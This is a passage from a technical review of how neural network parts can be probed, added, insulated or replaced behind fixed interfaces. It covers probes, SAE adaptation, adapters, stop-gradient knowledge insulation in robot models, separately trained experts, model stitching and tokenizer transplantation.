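Retrained linear probes can differ too, even when they classify equally well. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten toxicity probes trained on different subsets of the same data had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several probes on a maze-solving network reached 78% to 85% accuracy, but their directions varied across random seeds.

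Much of this disagreement may have no effect on the classification. Suppose activations vary by about 1 in their first coordinate and by 0.01 in their second. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32 but give nearly identical scores, because the second coordinate hardly changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the cosine by the covariance Σ of the activations:

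cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

The weighted cosine between the two probes in the example is above 0.999. It also predicted how well truthfulness probes would work outside their training domain, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Directions do not always differ this much. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a trained probe and the difference between two class averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 on a task where both separated the classes almost perfectly. Even differences that are harmless now could matter if the core changes later. If fine-tuning made the second coordinate in the example vary as much as the first, the two probes would begin to give different results.

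### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can also be accurate without revealing much about the core, because it can learn the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word appeared. The core cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them.

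Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The MLPs in the table are small nonlinear probes.

| Probe | Parts of speech, % correct | Random tags, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorizing. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0), probably because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

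Later papers dispute what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested it learned little by itself, so the paper questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the representations, which takes the probe's complexity into account.

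Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

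### Fitting the model to the SAE

One can also keep the SAE fixed and retrain the model. A model predicts text less well when an SAE's reconstructions replace a layer's activations. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) reduced this drop in performance by inserting a frozen SAE and training LoRA adapters in the model around it to bring its predictions closer to those of the original model.

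In tests on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this adaptation closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. For example, if inserting the SAE raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.60, adaptation would lower it to between 2.545 and 2.57. Training LoRA on only the layer right after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from training it on all later layers. However, predictions got worse on 37% of tokens.

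In these tests, Chen and colleagues trained only layers after the SAE. The SAE therefore received the same activations as before and made the same reconstruction errors. All the improvement came from later layers adapting to the reconstructions, so the smaller gap does not mean the SAE describes the original activations any better.

LoRA reduced the loss even though the adapted layers had no access to anything the SAE had discarded. At least part of the original loss must therefore have come from layers that could not properly read the reconstructions, much like readout misalignment. The rest could come from missing information, but it could also shrink with longer training, since LoRA was still improving when training ended.

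Findings about which inputs activate a feature apply to both the adapted model and the original, but findings about the feature's effects on later layers may not, because those effects may differ between the two. In experiments with TopK SAEs, Chen and colleagues also adapted layers before the SAE, which can change even how strongly features activate.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some applications, but argue that if an SAE will be used anyway, adapting the model to it brings the combined system closer to the original model. This is a good reason to adapt a model that will run with the SAE in place. But an auditor who wants to know how a deployed model works would still have to take any test of a feature's effects and repeat it on the unmodified model.

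## How can parts be added without changing the core?

Engineers can train new parts to read a network's core without changing it. The simplest design adds a new head that reads only the output of a frozen encoder, which serves as the core. Other designs let new parts read many layers of the core or share its computation. The designs differ in how much of the core they protect and in the drawbacks of that protection.

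### Progressive networks and adapters

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced an early design in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016). They trained an ordinary network, which they called a column, on the first task. For each later task they froze all the existing columns and trained a new one beside them. If aᵢ is the representation at layer i of the old column and bᵢ the one in the new column, the new column computes

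bᵢ = f(Wᵢbᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢaᵢ₋₁)

where training adjusts only Wᵢ and Uᵢ. The new column can therefore reuse anything the old one has learned, at any layer. No connection runs from b back to a, so the old column keeps its weights, its activations and its outputs however long the new one trains.

The network grows faster than the number of tasks because each new column reads every older one. If all the connecting matrices are equally large, ten tasks need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 matrices per layer, compared with 10 for ten separate networks. Someone also has to specify which task an input belongs to so that the network uses the right column, and later learning doesn't improve performance on the old tasks.

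Adapters are much smaller. Houlsby and colleagues (2019) inserted them between the frozen layers of BERT, where each adapter computes

h′ = h + U f(Dh)

The matrix D shrinks the representation h to a few numbers, and U expands it back to full width. If h has 1,024 numbers and D shrinks it to 64, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, while the MLP in the same block typically has 8.4 million. Houlsby and colleagues came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks by adding 3.6% more weights per task.

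An attached adapter changes the input of every later layer, so it disturbs other readers of those layers much as LoRA does. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly. The same is true of LoRA if engineers store the addition BA separately instead of merging it into the original weights. With either method, one pass through the network gives either the old behavior or the new one, so an application that needs both has to run the network twice.

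### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Adapters and progressive networks both rely on the frozen core already encoding most of what the new task needs. This is doubtful when the new task is controlling a robot. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bin", and outputs movements. Its backbone is usually a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web.

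Such a backbone outputs tokens one at a time, which is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, a model that outputs its movements as tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. Many robot models therefore have an action expert, a smaller set of new weights that reads the backbone and outputs continuous numbers such as joint angles. The related model π0, which has an action expert, can issue new commands about 10 times per second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST.

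Like the random head that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, the action expert starts from random weights, so it can damage the backbone if both train together. Driess and colleagues found that π0, which they trained this way, often ignored instructions. When told to put the spoon in the bin, it picked up a piece of trash.

Driess and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, freezing the backbone, and report 0% performance on folding shirts and on putting household items in a drawer. They attribute the failure to the backbone's training, which included no robot data and so left its representations without information that the expert needs.

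Knowledge insulation keeps training the backbone, but on predicting tokens, which it already does well. FAST compresses each recorded movement into a short series of tokens, and the backbone learns to predict them as if they were words. The backbone also continues to train on ordinary image-and-text data, such as captions. At the same time, the action expert learns the same movements as continuous numbers, but its errors do not change the backbone.

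### The loss and the stop-gradient

The action expert learns by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into a movement. In each training step, the program mixes a recorded movement a with noise ω:

m = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. From the mixture m, the expert has to predict ω − a, the direction that leads from the movement to the noise. When the robot is running, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the opposite direction.

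The joint loss adds the two objectives:

L = −Σ log p(next token) + α‖ω − a − g(m)‖²

Here g(m) is the expert's prediction and α sets the weight of the second term. Examples without robot movements, such as captions, contribute only to the first term.

The backbone and the expert meet only in the attention layers. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values with those weights. If b stands for the image and text tokens that the backbone processes and a for the expert's action tokens, the backbone computes

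E_b = P_bb V_b

where P_bb contains the attention weights among its own tokens. The action tokens attend to both groups:

(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax(Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ)

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

The symbol sg is the stop-gradient, which passes the backbone's keys and values to the expert unchanged but blocks the training signal on its way back. (The equations omit the mask that stops tokens from attending to certain others.)

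The stop-gradient has to cover both the backbone's keys and its values. Suppose an action token has a query of 1 and divides its attention equally between a backbone token with value 2 and an action token with value 0, both with keys of 0. The output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is squared error, the gradient is −1 for both the backbone token's value and its key, so an ordinary training step would raise both. If the stop-gradient covered only the value, training the expert could still change the backbone through the key. With both blocked, training can reduce the error only by adjusting the expert's own weights.

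The design protects the backbone in two ways. Backbone tokens never attend to action tokens, so attaching the expert does not change the backbone's activations for a given image and text. The stop-gradient prevents the expert's loss from changing the backbone's weights. Because the two terms of the loss train different weights, Driess and colleagues could set α to 1 without balancing the terms.

Robot training still changes the backbone under either protection. The token loss alters its weights, its activations and possibly the information that can be recovered from it, so a probe trained on the original vision-language model might fail on the insulated one. Driess and colleagues think the stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. Otherwise nothing would make the backbone encode what the expert needs, and the result would resemble the frozen version.

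### How much does the stop-gradient help?

Driess and colleagues compared their full method with a version trained without the stop-gradient. On the drawer task, in rooms the robot had never seen, the version without it had trouble following instructions and did much worse. On the table-clearing task, that version performed well when all the training data came from one type of robot but fell behind when the data came from many types. Training on image-and-text data also improved instruction following, even without the stop-gradient, so the benefit of blocking the gradient depends on what else the backbone is learning.

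The comparison with π0 shows a larger gain but doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well, but it lacked both the stop-gradient and the token loss. π0-FAST, which has only the token loss, learned as quickly as the insulated model, so most of the speed probably comes from the token loss. Predicting both kinds of output adds about 20% to the computation for a given number of training steps, but the model needs so many fewer steps that training takes less computation overall.

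On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks for real robots, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.09, so these differences could be due to chance.

An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, tested the stop-gradient on a different kind of added part. Their affordance head predicts where the robot's gripper should next make contact and marks the place on a heatmap. It reads several layers of a backbone with 2 billion weights. A small linear layer, the bridge, then adds one of the head's internal representations r to the visual tokens v that the action expert receives:

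v′ = v + Wr

The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups, with 500 trials per group. The Goal tasks depend most on understanding the instruction, and the Long tasks have several stages.

| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affordance head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Head without stop-gradient | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
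| Head with stop-gradient, W starts at zero | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Head with stop-gradient, W starts at random | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

With the head attached but no stop-gradient, the model scored 7.6 points lower than it did without the head. Nearly all of the drop was in the Goal tasks, which suggests that the head's training signal mainly disrupted how the backbone processes language. With the stop-gradient, the head raised the average by up to 3.1 points.

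The size of the 10.7-point difference between the best version and the unprotected one is uncertain, because the unprotected run came from a preliminary setup and each version had only one random seed. In another preliminary run, the same change lowered success on the Goal tasks to below 32%, about half the figure in the table. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, since a 29-point loss on the Goal tasks is far larger than chance variation over 500 trials.

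In this experiment, only the affordance head's gradients were blocked from reaching the backbone, while the action expert's still reached it. The results therefore support shielding a core from an added part, but the experiment does not replicate the full method of Driess and colleagues.

The last two rows of the table show a further trade-off. Many add-ons start at zero, as LoRA does. An and colleagues found that a bridge that started at zero hardly grew, apparently because the visual tokens already gave the expert the information it needed. In a closely related version that also started at zero, switching off the bridge after training did not reduce performance. A bridge with random starting weights disrupted the model for the first few hundred steps, but the expert learned to rely on it. In preliminary experiments, switching off such a bridge lowered success on the Goal tasks by 28 points.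 The more useful bridge could therefore no longer be removed without hurting performance, even though its gradients had never reached the backbone.

### Adoption in later robot models

Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, trace how Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, came to use knowledge insulation in its later models. For π0.5, the company first trained the backbone on movement tokens alone, then attached the action expert in a second phase, in which gradients could flow freely. Knowledge insulation merged the two phases into one, and the company used it for π0.6.

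Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use insulation in *LabVLA*, a model for laboratory work such as pouring liquids and heating beakers. They place the stop-gradient on the backbone's hidden states, before the expert computes anything from them. LabVLA succeeded in 71.1% of simulated trials, compared with 63.3% for π0, the next best model. But they also trained LabVLA on laboratory demonstrations they generated themselves, so its lead is weak evidence for the effect of insulation alone.

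*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of insulation. It compared four versions of a two-armed robot model, with and without insulation and with and without training to name the next step of a task. Each version made 150 attempts at six real tasks.

| Training to name the next step | Success without insulation | Success with insulation |
|---|---|---|
| No | 17.3% | 26.0% |
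| Yes | 24.7% | 28.0% |

The figures were higher with insulation in both rows, but each has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The gain of 3.3 points in the second row could easily be due to chance, and the gain of 8.7 in the first is only suggestive. Results also varied by task. Among the versions that learned to name steps, the one with insulation folded towels successfully in 32% of attempts, compared with 44% for the one without. Choghari and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training are necessary to preserve the backbone's general knowledge, but these numbers are not enough to show that.

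Freezing the backbone can work better than it did for Driess and colleagues. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes NVIDIA's GR00T series, in which version N1.5 kept its backbone frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning. According to its release notes, N1.5 scored 93.3% for following instructions on a humanoid robot, up from 46.6% for the previous version, though other parts of the model had also changed. NVIDIA then unfroze the top four layers of the backbone in version N1.6. The 0% result from Driess and colleagues therefore probably reflects their particular backbone, tasks and training data, and does not rule out frozen backbones for robots in general.

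### Experts trained apart

A new part of a language model may have to add knowledge of a whole field, which is more than a small adapter can easily hold. A mixture-of-experts model has room for this because each of its blocks has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small router chooses which experts process each token. Engineers usually train all the experts together, but they can also train them separately and combine them later.

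In Branch-Train-MiX (2024), Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained copies of one model on different kinds of data. They then used the MLPs of each copy as experts in a combined model, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the whole combination on all the data. The averaging and the final training both change the shared layers, so the method does not keep the core fixed. The final training also requires bringing all the data together.

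*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed both drawbacks. Its method is meant to let organizations such as hospitals or publishers contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organization starts from the same public model and builds a version with two experts, both copied from the public model's MLPs. It freezes one expert and the attention layers, then trains the other expert on its own data. Shi and colleagues found that experts trained without the frozen expert drifted too far apart to combine well. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well with one another.

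The router has to work without joint training too. It gives expert i a score of rᵢ·x for a token with representation x, selects the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Each organization first sets its own vector rᵢ to the average of its documents' embeddings, which come from an existing text-embedding model, and then fine-tunes it along with the expert. The public expert's vector stays frozen. To combine the experts, one only has to stack their vectors into a single matrix.

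During training, each new expert competes only with the public one, so its scores may be too high once other experts join. Shi and colleagues correct for this by adding a negative constant to every new expert's score. Suppose a router that selects two experts per token scores the public expert 1.0, a news expert 1.3 and a mathematics expert 1.1. It would normally select the news and mathematics experts, but a constant of −0.2 lowers their scores to 1.1 and 0.9, so it selects the news and public experts instead.

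Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Their largest model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. Over 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms, so a score of 30 would rise to about 42. It also outperformed earlier ways of merging models by 10.1% and did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data with the same amount of computing.

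Developers can remove an expert by deleting its MLPs and its router vector. The model loses what the expert had learned, and the router sends the tokens to other experts. The data of the organization that trained the expert influenced no other weights, so the remaining model is the same as if that organization had never taken part. An optional step to improve the routing weakens this guarantee slightly. Organizations can select public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developers then tune all the router vectors together on these documents. The vectors that remain after a removal may therefore still reflect what the removed data looked like.

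FlexOlmo keeps the public model's weights fixed, but the model's activations change whenever a new expert processes a token, because the expert's output enters the residual stream. A probe built for the public model would have to work on these changed activations. Removing all the new experts restores the public model exactly.

### Experts for new skills

FlexOlmo adds knowledge through further pretraining, but developers also want to add skills that come from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers and reinforcement learning. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that FlexOlmo's recipe did not work well for post-training, because experts performed significantly worse when all the shared layers stayed frozen.

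Pretraining may mostly add knowledge, which the MLPs can store, while post-training may also have to change which tokens the model attends to. Post-training can also introduce new tokens, such as a marker for the start of a reasoning passage, and a frozen embedding layer cannot learn representations for them.

Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. Each new expert again trains beside a frozen copy of the original MLPs. All shared layers stay frozen during the first stage, which is further pretraining on a large collection of text about the new field. When the expert learns from example answers, the input embeddings and the output head can also change. During reinforcement learning, all the shared layers can change. The developers then average the different versions of the shared layers, freeze everything except the router, and train the router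 on 5% of the example answers.

Morrison and colleagues started from a model with 7 billion weights and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. In the table, joint retraining means training one model on all four fields together. The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
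| Original model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Joint retraining, post-training only | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| Joint retraining, including further pretraining | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

BAR scores within 1.4 points of the most thorough joint retraining, whose lead comes mainly from code. The comparison favors BAR in one respect, because its combined model has five sets of MLPs and the retrained models have one.

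BAR's main advantage is that updates require less training. If a developer adds four fields one at a time and retrains on every field so far each time, that takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of single-field training. BAR takes four rounds, plus a short round of router training after each. Each of the four uses somewhat more compute than an ordinary round because the expert trains beside a frozen partner.

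The experts hardly interfere with one another. Adding the safety expert to a model that already had the other three raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed no other category by more than 2 points. But an expert's influence no longer stays within its own MLPs. The mathematics and code experts change the attention layers during reinforcement learning, and these changes are included when the shared layers are averaged. Deleting the mathematics expert's MLPs would therefore leave part of its training behind, so FlexOlmo's guarantee about removed data does not apply here. A developer would have to average the shared layers again without that expert and retrain the router.

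The chat score also falls, from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the model keeps a frozen copy of the original MLPs to preserve its original abilities. This is a larger drop than with either form of joint retraining. Morrison and colleagues describe their method as adding experts without degrading existing domains, which holds for the newly added skills but not for chat. The frozen MLPs now receive their inputs from averaged attention layers and share their tokens with other experts, so they can behave differently even though their weights haven't changed.

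## Can one part be replaced behind a fixed interface?

Replacing part of a network is harder than adding a new part, because the rest of the network has learned to work with the old part's representations. The replacement has to keep to the same format, or interface. Unlike a software interface, which programmers write down, the interface between two layers exists only in the weights on either side. Engineers therefore have to train the new part to fit or learn a translation between the parts.

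### Joining two networks

Model stitching, now used to measure similarity, began as a test of whether networks' parts are interchangeable. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, kept the upper layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its lower layers with those of other networks. Connecting the two parts directly gave an error rate above 99%. They then trained a linear stitching layer between the parts on ImageNet. The table shows the resulting error rates in percent, compared with 43% for the original AlexNet.

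| Layers replaced | New layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and photographs of places | Trained on photographs of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| First two | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| First three | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| First four | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| First five | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The first two layers are nearly interchangeable whatever the network learned from, while the fifth depends much more on the training data.

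Bansal and colleagues found closer matches in newer networks. Stitching added at most 3 points of error when two networks differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5 when one had learned from labels and the other without them. They also improved a network by replacing its lower layers with those of a network that had trained longer, on more data or with wider layers. Old upper layers can therefore benefit from a better core if engineers train one linear layer to connect them. Armstrong and colleagues used a similar method to move probes from one model to another.

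### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

A joined network can perform well even if the new core does not supply what the reader used to receive. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still reached high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer produced unfamiliar representations that happened to lead to the right answers.

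Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by comparing two ways to train the stitching layer T. Let f be the lower half of one network, g the upper half of the other, and r g's original lower half. The usual method, task loss matching, minimizes the error of the final answer, ℓ(g(T(f(x))), y). Direct matching instead minimizes the distance to the representation g originally received, ‖T(f(x)) − r(x)‖.

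The test used ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Each method was used to find the layer most similar to a given layer. The correct match is the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same design. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Two networks, convolutional | Two networks, transformer |
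|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

With task loss matching, the best substitute for a transformer layer usually appeared to be a different layer of the same network rather than the layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to representations outside the range that the upper half of the network normally receives. Direct matching avoids the problem within a single network, but between two transformers it is hardly better than task loss matching.

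Smith and colleagues also stitched a core trained to recognize colors to the upper layers of a network trained on gray handwritten digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on plain patches of color, each labeled with a digit. The joined network was 100% correct at every layer they tried, although the images contained no digits. In another test, they stitched an ImageNet core to a network that classified bird songs. On ten classes of photographs, the joined network was 88.4% correct when they stitched just before the output layer, but only 15.4% correct at the earliest point they tried. The bird song network was 78.0% correct on its own task.

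Smith and colleagues think this works because the representations form well-separated clusters. Suppose a core sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters whose centers span nine dimensions. A linear layer with an offset can then move the ten centers to any ten positions, including those where the receiving network expects the digits 0 to 9, even if the clusters don't represent digits.

A successful stitch therefore shows that the combined network can do the task on data like the stitching layer's training data. That may be enough for an engineer, but the replacement brings its own weaknesses. For example, if background color usually predicts the digit, a core that uses only color will pass the test and then fail when the colors change.

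Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They adjust random noise until the new core represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. If the core represents only color, for example, a red blur could match a red 7. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images to reproduce the complete receiving network's outputs, then test it on real images. If the receiving network distinguishes shapes, its outputs for the blur and the 7 differ, so the stitching layer learns the wrong targets and agreement on real images falls.

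This test revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, including some between normal networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images. Athanasiadis and colleagues used only one type of convolutional network and only datasets with ten classes, so it is unclear how well the test would work for large transformers.

### New embeddings for a language model

A transformer's input embeddings are a table with one vector for each token. Replacing the table gives the model a new vocabulary, and the layers above can stay the same if the new vectors are compatible with them.

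Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, moved an English BERT model to other languages by replacing its embeddings. They first trained the model on English text. Then they froze all the layers above the embeddings and trained new embeddings on text in a second language. They put the English embeddings back, froze them, and fine-tuned the other layers on an English task. Finally, they swapped in the second-language embeddings and tested the model on the same task in that language.

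On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, the basic replacement method averaged 67.8%. Models trained jointly on English and the second language, with equally large separate vocabularies, averaged 71.1%. The replacement method reached 70.0% with newly learned position embeddings, which encode word order, and with random noise added to the embeddings during fine-tuning so that the layers above would tolerate unfamiliar vectors. But the noise lowered English accuracy on XNLI from 83.8% to 81.7% and average accuracy on a document classification test from 80.0% to 76.7%.

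The layers above the embeddings were frozen only while the new embeddings were training. Training on the English task later changed those layers, but the new embeddings still worked with them. Freezing the English embeddings probably helped, because the layers still had to work with vectors in the old format while they learned the task.

How well the method works depends on the original model. In *Embedding structure matters* (2023), applying it to XLM-R, a model already trained on many languages, gave worse results than using XLM-R unchanged. The paper attributes this partly to XLM-R keeping different languages, or at least different scripts, in separate regions of its embedding space. New embeddings that start at random in a single region do not end up in the right one.

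Engineers now use similar methods to change a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes one that needs no training. To add a token to a model, it takes a second model that already has the token and writes the token's vector there as a combination of the vectors of a few tokens that both models share. It then applies the same coefficients to the first model's vectors. If "lemonade" is about 0.6 times "lemon" plus 0.5 times "drink" in the second model, its vector in the first model is set to 0.6 times that model's "lemon" vector plus 0.5 times its "drink" vector.

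*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used this method to give three Qwen3 models a Portuguese tokenizer, which reduced their vocabulary from 151,000 tokens to 49,000. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but got worse on easier ones that depend more on fluent language modeling. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) instead trains only the vectors of the new tokens, using the original model's internal representations as the target. Results were best when the target came from the middle layers.

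Replacing a part can preserve some abilities and damage others. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) replaced Llama 3.2 3B's tokenizer with Qwen 2's, added new embedding and output layers, and trained the new model to imitate the original. The new model stayed close to the original on several knowledge tests but scored only 30.6 on following instructions. A model made with another transfer method scored 62.8, close to the original, so the loss came from the training method rather than the change of tokenizer.

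### Replacing a module gradually

The layers that read from a module in the middle of a network have been trained on its outputs. If engineers replace that module with one that has random weights (a cold start), those layers receive activations unlike any they trained on. Their outputs become unreliable, and so does the training signal they pass back to the new module. If the later layers can also train, they start adapting to the untrained module's outputs and may lose some of what they had learned.

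Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, avoid the sudden change by running the old module T and the new module S side by side. If x is the residual stream and h is its normalized value, the layer computes

x′ = x + αT(h) + (1 − α)S(h)

The weight α on the old module's output starts at 1, so the network initially behaves as before. The weight falls to 0.3 over the first 10% of training and to zero by 20%, when the old module can be removed. Suppose x is 0.5, the old module outputs 1 and the untrained one outputs −3. The next layer normally receives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Replacing the module immediately would change this to −2.5, but with α = 0.9 the next layer receives 1.1. An optional extra loss, ‖S(h) − T(h)‖², trains the new module to copy the old one. It adds little computation because the program already computes both outputs.

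An earlier method, BERT-of-Theseus, randomly chooses the old or new module at each step. If the new module is chosen half the time and its gradient is 1 when chosen, the gradient will be either 1 or 0 at random. Blending the two modules with a fixed weight of one half would make it 0.5 every time. Bradbury and colleagues prove that blending removes this source of randomness, though other noise remains.

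The paper tests the method on a small vision transformer by replacing attention modules with new ones of the same type. Blending reached a given accuracy sooner than random selection, but the final accuracies were similar, at about 78% to 80%. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed. All the layers were trainable during the replacement, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works with a frozen core, even though the paper presents it as a solution to that problem. It also didn't test switching to a different type of attention, which is the main reason engineers would want to replace the module.

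### Keeping stored search vectors usable

An image search system computes a vector for every stored image and compares it with the vector of each new query. If a company trains a better core, it normally has to recompute the vectors for all the stored images, because vectors from separately trained cores are not comparable. For example, if the old core put cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), and the new one did the opposite, a new photograph of a cat would match the stored images of dogs.

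Shen and colleagues (2020) proposed backward-compatible training to avoid this. The new core φ trains through its own classifier h and also through the old classifier h_old, whose weights stay frozen:

L = ℓ(h(φ(x)), y) + λℓ(h_old(φ(x)), y)

Here y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the second term. In the example, the old classifier would label the new core's cats as dogs, so the second term would push their representations back towards (1, 0). The old classifier acts as the interface, and the new core can change in any way that still lets the old classifier label its representations correctly.

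They consider the new core compatible if new queries find old vectors more accurately, on average, than old queries did, so some searches can still get worse. The second term can also limit the new core's improvement, because the old classifier preserves the old arrangement of classes even where a better one exists. A larger λ keeps the new core more compatible with the stored vectors but leaves it less room to depart from that arrangement.

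Biondi and colleagues fix the classifier before training any core, so they don't have to use an old one. They give each class a vector at one corner of a regular simplex, the evenly spaced arrangement that class means approach in neural collapse. With K classes, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(K − 1). Some corners can stay free for future classes. Every new core trains towards the same corners, so the representation of a class should stay in about the same place. Biondi and colleagues call such representations stationary, and showed in 2024 that they come as close as possible to satisfying the formal definition of compatibility.

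This stability limits what the core can express. A simplex for 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions, even if most of the classes do not exist yet. All classes must be equally far apart, so a leopard is as far from a jaguar as from a truck. A core that could put similar animals close together might do better in searches for species it had not seen in training. The fixed corners also do not determine where each image lies around its corner, so two cores can agree on an image's class and still rank similar images differently.

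### Interfaces made of named concepts

Another approach is to define the interface in terms that people understand. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the core predicts a list of named concepts and the reader uses only that list:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

For a photograph of a bird, c might contain scores for "yellow beak" and "striped wings", and y would be the species. A person can correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes. If the concepts have a fixed meaning, engineers should also be able to replace g or f without changing the other.

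Replacement fails if the scores carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the core gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.95 for ducks and 0.85 for blackbirds, both of which have yellow beaks. If the core g and the reader f train together, f can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. A new core that scores both at 0.9 would be just as accurate about beaks, but the old reader could no longer distinguish the birds. A person who changed the score to 1 would also erase this information.

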